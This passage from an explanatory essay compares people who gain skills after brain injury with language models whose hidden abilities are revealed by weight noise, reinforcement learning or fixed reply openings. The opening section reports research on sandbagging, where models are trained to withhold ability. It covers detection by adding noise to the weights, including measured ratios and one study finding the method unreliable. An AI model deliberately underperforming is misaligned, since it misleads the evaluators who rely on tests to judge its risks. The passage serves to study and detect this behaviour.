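Researchers repeated the random changes to the models' weights with five different sets of random numbers. Normal models had ratios between 1.00 and 1.14, and models that were withholding ability had higher ratios. Mistral Large, which has about 120 billion weights, went from 66.6% to 100% on a set of 30 problems.

The ratio uses the highest of many scores, so luck can push it above 1 even if the noise has no effect. But luck can't plausibly explain the Mistral Large result. A model with a two-thirds chance of solving each problem would solve all 30 about once in 190,000 attempts. Across 100 different combinations of noise, the chance of at least one perfect score would be about one in 1,900.

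A model that deliberately underperforms has to work out how to perform well and then avoid doing so. Random changes to its weights can sometimes disrupt the second step more than the first. This result supports the idea behind premise 5, that random damage can release a suppressed ability. But the researchers knew before they changed the weights that the model had both the ability and the restraint, whereas nobody knows whether either was present before the injury in someone who starts painting after brain damage.

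A small reproduction suggests that the restraint can be quite superficial. *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, a forum post, tested the Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on 350 GSM8K questions, using ten sets of random numbers and five noise levels. Performance recovered with only some of the ten sets. When the model was sandbagging, its score depended strongly on how often it skipped the step-by-step working and just gave a number. So the noise may have helped mainly by getting the model to write out its working again, which is closer to a change of style than to a new skill.

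*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports a less encouraging check on two models with 70 billion weights. The average improvement ratio was 1.094 (standard deviation 0.116) on tasks where the models were withholding and 1.038 (standard deviation 0.076) on tasks where they were not. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.018), but the ratios varied too much to be a reliable guide to any single task. If the ratios follow bell curves, a cut-off halfway between the averages would catch about 60% of the withholding cases and wrongly flag about 36% of the others.

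The researchers concluded that the method was unreliable and could not distinguish withholding from ordinary underperformance. A model might do better with noise because something had been suppressing its ability, or because it had been using a poor answer format or stopping too soon. The same difficulty arises when a patient draws better after an injury.

### The size of the models

Most of this evidence comes from models that are small by the standards of late 2026.

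| Experiment | Model size, in billions of weights |
|---|---|
| Gan and Isola, how often noise helps | 0.5 to 32 |
| Gan and Isola, select and vote | 0.5 to 8 |
| Dufour and colleagues, language tasks | 0.5 to 7 |
| Cendra and colleagues, best single variant | 0.5 to 3 |
| Tice and colleagues, withheld ability | Up to about 120 |
| *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, withheld ability | 70 |

In October 2026, the French company Mistral released the 1 trillion weights of Mistral Large 4. The model is 125 times the size of the largest model in the main select-and-vote experiments and about eight times the size of the largest in the tests for withheld ability. The gap is smaller if we count only the weights that the model uses at one time, which number 49 billion according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). The strongest models of late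 2026 are closed, so outside researchers cannot add noise to their weights. The developers do not appear to have published the sizes of these models.

The existing results give no clear prediction for much larger models. Gan and Isola found that as models grew, a larger share of variants matched or beat the original, but selection and voting helped less once the original scored well. To test whether noise still reveals anything in a much larger model, researchers would need problems that the model usually fails. They would also need to give the unchanged model as many attempts at each problem as the altered variants get, and compare the results on questions not used in the selection.

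## Whether training reveals or creates a language model's abilities

Random changes to the weights can raise a model's score without teaching it anything. Deliberate training is harder to interpret, because all of a model's abilities come from training. If a model does far better at maths after a few hundred more training steps, those steps may have taught it to reason or led it to use reasoning it had already learned.

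### When a model counts as able

It is too broad to say that a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some conditions, such as when given a suitable prompt. A model instructed to answer "Friday" to every question will give the correct weekday for 17 August 1979 even if it can't work out weekdays, and a model that has memorised a test will answer all of it correctly even if it can't solve similar problems.

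Philosophers have therefore adapted the conditional analysis, the view that a person can do whatever they would do if they tried. In their version, a model can do a task if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever the best explanation of its output is that it is attempting the task. Testers can check for an attempt by changing the question. The answer should stay the same if they write the date as "August 17th, 1979", but it should change if they ask about 18 August, and the model that always answers "Friday" fails this second check.

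Under this account, a model that rarely attempts a task could qualify as able to do it on the basis of a few cases. Nobody can try every prompt, so no number of failures proves that the right conditions don't exist. The account also doesn't limit what a prompt may contain. Fifty pages of calendar lessons would count as a condition if they were in the prompt, but training on the same pages would produce a different model. Whether the model had the ability before the lessons would then depend on whether they were given as a prompt or as training data.

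All four meanings of "latent" have counterparts in models. A model trained to withhold an ability has a blocked skill. A model whose internal activity contains an answer that never reaches its output has a hidden process. A model that improves greatly with a little training has a readiness to learn. A model that could work through a problem but usually just gives a number has an unused ability. Most of the dispute about training concerns the last two.

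### One success in 256 attempts

Researchers often measure what a model could do with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of being right, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that answers a question correctly once in 100 tries will probably seem unable to answer it when tested once. With 256 attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92%.

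Whether an occasional correct answer reflects a hidden ability or a lucky guess picked out by a checker depends partly on how often guessing would succeed. Random guessing is almost certain to name the right weekday for a date at least once in 256 tries, so a high pass@256 on calendar dates is not evidence of ability. But guessing will essentially never produce a working 50-line program, so a model that succeeds once in every 100 attempts must already have most of what the task requires.

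Even so, a user with 256 programs and no way to test them would not know which two or three worked, and the model cannot identify them alone. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) deals with this by counting a problem as within a model's capability only if the chance of success exceeds a set threshold, which excludes "lucky guesses". That is sensible, but the threshold is a convention. A model that succeeds 1% of the time lacks the ability by most standards, but it is still very different from one that never succeeds.

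### The case that training only sharpens

The dispute is mainly about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to each problem, a program marks them right or wrong, and the training makes those marked right more likely. Models trained this way improve so much at maths and programming that many researchers assumed the training taught them new ways to reason.

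Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by comparing models trained with reinforcement learning to the models they started from. For maths, the starting models were base models, which have learned only to predict text. The trained models solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and maths problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead after 128 attempts.

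Training can raise a model's single-attempt score while lowering its pass@256, the chance that it solves a problem at least once in 256 attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, and training raises its success rate to 50% on one problem but lowers it to zero on the other. Its average single-attempt score rises from 1% to 25%, but its average pass@256 falls from 92% to 50%. Yue and colleagues found that, during training, the single-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

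They also checked whether the base models were just guessing. They read the working for the hardest school maths problems that the base model had solved, and 24 of 25 had at least one valid solution. On a much harder competition, five of six problems did, leaving out one unclear case. So most of these rare successes were not just guesses, though the samples were small.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model sets an upper limit on what this kind of training achieves. The evidence supports that for the models and training runs they examined, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning in general has this limit. They also tested distillation, in which a model trains on worked solutions written by a stronger one, but there the distilled model beat its base model at every number of attempts. This is unsurprising, since the solutions contained information the base model did not have.

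### Training with random rewards

If training mostly brings out what a model has already learned, the rewards might not need to be accurate. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. Its score on the MATH-500 competition problems rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards often produced no improvement in Llama and OLMo models.

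Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to a limit on how much each update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 2% can rise only to 2.4%, while one at 90% can rise to 100%. The limit therefore restricts rare choices more than common ones, so training can strengthen the model's existing tendencies even when the rewards are noise. Qwen already tended to write its reasoning as program code, and the share of answers that did this rose from 65% to over 90%.

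Random rewards may instead have helped Qwen recall stored answers, a mechanism that *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also proposes. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the same Qwen model only the first 60% of each MATH-500 question. It completed 54.6% of the questions word for word and gave the right answer to 53.6% of them. Llama completed 3.8%. On a newer set of problems, Qwen completed none. The MATH-500 questions had almost certainly leaked into Qwen's training text.

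Wu and colleagues then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic. Correct rewards produced steady gains, while random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable improvement. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) replies that researchers had seen leaks only in test sets such as MATH-500. This is a weak objection because the famous gain occurred on MATH-500.

Part of the gain may also come from the prompt format. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat layout lowered the base model's score, and that much of the apparent benefit of training only brought the score back to its level without the layout. A blog post by Shao's group, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that a "spurious prompt" improved the model's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training.

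However, leaks and formatting do not explain everything. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems and copies of an OLMo model saved at different points in its original training. Early copies barely improved even with correct rewards. A copy from the end of the main training phase gained 79.5 points on average with correct rewards but 4.3 with random ones. A slightly later copy, which had begun training on more carefully selected material, gained 26.8 points on average with random rewards.

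In one experiment, they replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, no run got above 23%. Neither the random tokens nor the rewards contained any arithmetic, so the model must have learned its arithmetic earlier.

These results are erratic. The average gain of 26.8 points came from four of eight runs, and across twelve later copies the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8. Training on random rewards seems to resemble adding noise to the weights, which sometimes produces a setting where the model uses abilities it already has. The instability also lessens the conflict with Wu and colleagues, who found it too. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) lists the update limit, leaked questions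 and the strength of the starting model as competing explanations and calls the question open.

### Two tokens that start the reasoning

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, so it may have taught the model something. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, avoided this problem by leaving the weights unchanged. They fixed the first two tokens of every reply and let the base model write the rest.

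For Olmo-3-7B, the first token was a full stop followed by a blank line, and the second was "Okay". This opening raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version trained by reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-14B, the opening "Alright," raised accuracy from 72% to 87%.

The researchers found these openings without using correct answers. They took 20 that the model was already fairly likely to produce, tried each on 30 problems, and chose the one that made the model's repeated answers agree most with each other. Choosing one opening out of 20 conveys at most about 4.3 bits of information, far less than the choice of 50 noisy variants did, so here too the ability must have come from the original weights.

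Longer answers explain only part of the improvement. The "Okay" opening increased the average reply from about 4,800 tokens to 6,700, but some other openings produced replies twice that long and did worse than no fixed opening. The "Okay" opening also did better when the researchers cut all replies to the same length.

Reinforcement learning favored the same opening, raising the probability that Olmo started with "Okay" from 0.14 to 0.65. The base and trained models differed most in their first two tokens. After that, they mostly predicted the same next token when given the same preceding text. When the base model continued an opening written by the trained model, it reached the trained model's accuracy.

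Starting a reply with "Okay" works because of the model's training data. In a later part of Olmo's training data, 83% of the artificial examples of step-by-step reasoning begin with that word. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout this material and reran a shortened version of the training. Starting a reply with "Chicken" then gave 37.2% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% when the same opening was used with a model trained on the unedited text. When they instead edited the data so that "Okay" introduced questions rather than reasoning, accuracy with the "Okay" opening fell to 0.2%.

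This is the clearest case of an unused ability in a model. The model could reason through the problems but often didn't because of how it began its reply. This could happen without anything suppressing the reasoning. The result also depends on the model's history, and none of the openings the researchers tried worked for Llama-3.1-8B. They acknowledge that longer, multi-stage training may add abilities that no opening could bring out.

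### Where bringing out ends and creating begins

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose a general criterion. Training elicits an ability if it makes more likely something the model could already produce within a practical number of attempts. It creates an ability if it brings something new within reach. Their mathematics, borrowed from the physics of free energy, describes reinforcement learning that penalises a model for moving away from its starting point. The best compromise between reward and penalty is:

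new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.1, and a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer gets 0. The formula then multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^10, or about 22,000. If the model was right once in 10,000 attempts, it will now be right 69% of the time. If it was right once in a billion, it will now be right about once in 45,000. An answer that had zero probability will still have zero probability.

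A gain from 0.01% to 69% would look like a new ability to anyone who made only a few attempts before training, even though training only changed how often the model gave answers it could already produce. But Li and Liu's boundary between elicitation and creation depends on the number of attempts allowed. The same gain would count as elicitation if the limit were 100,000 attempts and as creation if it were 100. The dispute is therefore partly about words, and it helps to state the success rate before training instead of using either label.

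Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, also measures whether the model can carry out each step of a solution separately. If the model already produces some complete solutions, reinforcement learning can make them more frequent. If it knows the steps but can't put them together, it has to learn how. If it lacks some of the steps, it probably needs to be taught them first.

Qu tested this on three small models with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, so 48213 becomes 82134. The other adds 3 to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum, so 82134 becomes 12134. After training on each operation separately, all three models performed both almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 problems that combined them, even with 64 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning then produced no improvement in two of the models, but the third, Gemma, solved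 47.6% of combined problems with a single attempt at each.

The difference turned out to be a few lucky successes. Gemma had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which gave the training something to reward. It had the parts and a very rare success, and it learned the rest by practice, so it would be misleading to say that it could already do the task. Derek Amato, who played guitar before piano, may have been in a similar position.

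Other evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can add abilities. Qu cites an experiment by L. Yuan, W. Chen and colleagues in which models learned to combine functions they had practised only one at a time, and then used this skill in new settings. Qu also cites R. Bansal and colleagues, who found that applying reinforcement learning directly to partly trained models could raise their success rate when they had many attempts at a problem as well as when they had few.

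*Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (Deng, 2026) makes a more dramatic claim, which needs caution. Deng trained Mathstral-7B on prompts that each included a smaller model's wrong solution to a different problem. Of the 60 problems on the 2025 and 2026 AIME, an American maths competition, the trained model solved 13 that the original had never solved and failed on two that the original had solved. Pass@1024 rose from 58.4% to 72.6% on the 2025 problems and from 62.7% to 71.7% on the 2026 ones.

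But every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would give a pass@1024 of 1 − 0.999^1024, or 64%, about the same as the original model's. Deng gives one of the most striking changes as 0% to 84.4%. The trained model produced 2,048 answers to each problem in each of two runs, and 84.4% is the average for two right answers in one run and four in the other. That is six right answers in 4,096 attempts, and random guessing would produce about four.

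Another problem went from 0% to 100%, far more right answers than guessing would give. So there may be some real expansion, but the count of 13 probably overstates it. On the 2024 competition, the original model had "solved" four problems that the trained one did not, but Deng found no valid solution to any of them. Ordinary reinforcement learning also scored higher than Deng's method on that competition, 73.0% against 68.3%.

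Nearly all these experiments used models with between 1 and 32 billion weights, which are small for 2026. They show that training can both reveal abilities and create them. On maths problems like those in MATH-500, for models whose earlier training had included a great deal of worked reasoning, most of the gain seems to come from using that reasoning more reliably.

### What a failed test leaves open

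Olmo-3-7B would have seemed mediocre at mathematics to anyone who tested it without the right two tokens. A failed test therefore does not show that a model lacks an ability. At most, it puts an upper bound on the model's success rate under the conditions of the test. If a model fails all 64 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 4.6% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range), and a different prompt could raise it much further.

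Failure on a simpler task doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability either. Some of Qu's models were trained on the digit-adding operation only as part of combined problems. They sometimes used it correctly in those problems but almost always failed when asked to perform it alone.

Two models with the same score can also differ in how much they gain from training. Mao and colleagues found two saved copies of OLMo that both scored 3.5% on arithmetic. After identical training with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other 55%.

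Researchers in 2026 have proposed several ways to make failures more informative:

- Repeat and group the questions. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failure as an observation, since the cause could be ambiguous wording or a marking error, and looks for consistent failure across similar questions.
- Search for a better prompt or opening. The method of Wang and colleagues needs no answer key, so testers could use it on problems nobody has solved.
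- Supply part of the solution. Qu suggests giving the model the first few steps and measuring how often it finishes. A large improvement suggests that it knows the later steps but can't reach them.
- Train the model a little and test it again. This can reveal an ability that prompts miss, but training with correct answers may also teach the task. Random rewards avoid that problem, at the cost of erratic results.
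- Read the working as well as the score. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that records of models' work still contained signs of differences in capability after their scores had become too high to separate them. Comparing the records in pairs worked best.

None of these can prove that an ability is absent, because there is always another prompt to try. Testers can report how hard they searched, so that readers know what a failure rules out. If the test is meant to assess the risk of misuse, it makes little practical difference whether an hour of cheap training revealed a dangerous skill or created it.

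### Brains and models compared

Experiments on models can answer questions that the human cases do not, but the experiments and the cases differ in ways that affect what we can infer from one about the other.

| | People with new skills | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier learning | Usually uncertain, with few tests from before the injury | Researchers can examine and even edit the training text of open models |
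| Inhibition | Possible, and well established for simpler behaviour in animals | Needed only in special cases, such as models trained to withhold an ability |
| Learning after the change | Continues, often with hours of daily practice | None after a fixed opening or weight noise, but further training is itself learning |
| Controls | Sham stimulation and comparison groups, but no second copy of the patient | Identical copies, the same questions and a change that researchers can undo |

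Premise 1, that the new performance is skilled, is easier to check in models because maths problems have right answers. The premise is still false when a model's gain comes from seeing the test questions during training, learning the expected answer format, or being allowed enough guesses.

Premise 2, that the ability did not show before, is only loosely true of models. When researchers gave the base models the same problems hundreds of times, many of the models occasionally solved them. Nobody asked the businessman who began painting at 56 to make hundreds of serious drawings before then, so we don't know whether he could occasionally have made a good one.

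Premise 3, that there was no time to learn, holds completely for a fixed opening, which leaves the weights unchanged, but not for reinforcement learning, which gives the model a lot of practice. People who become artists after brain damage are closer to the reinforcement learning case, because they keep learning while they paint.

Premise 4, that damage only takes things away, has no close counterpart in language models, since a fixed opening adds two tokens and removes nothing. A better argument for models is that if a change is too small to contain a skill, and nothing else taught the skill afterwards, the skill must predate the change. A stroke doesn't teach painting either, but the patient may spend hundreds of hours learning to paint in the months after it, so the skill need not predate the stroke.

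According to Premise 5, the ability was already there and something held it back. Only the first part is true of Olmo, which could reason through the problems but didn't because it was more likely to begin its answers in other ways. An ability can therefore go unused without being inhibited, so finding an unused ability in a patient would not be evidence of a suppressor in the brain.

The results from the models don't support premise 6, that everyone has the ability. The effect depended on what each model had learned, and it was missing in early copies of OLMo and, as far as anyone has found, in Llama. There is no record that the businessman had comparable training before he began to paint.
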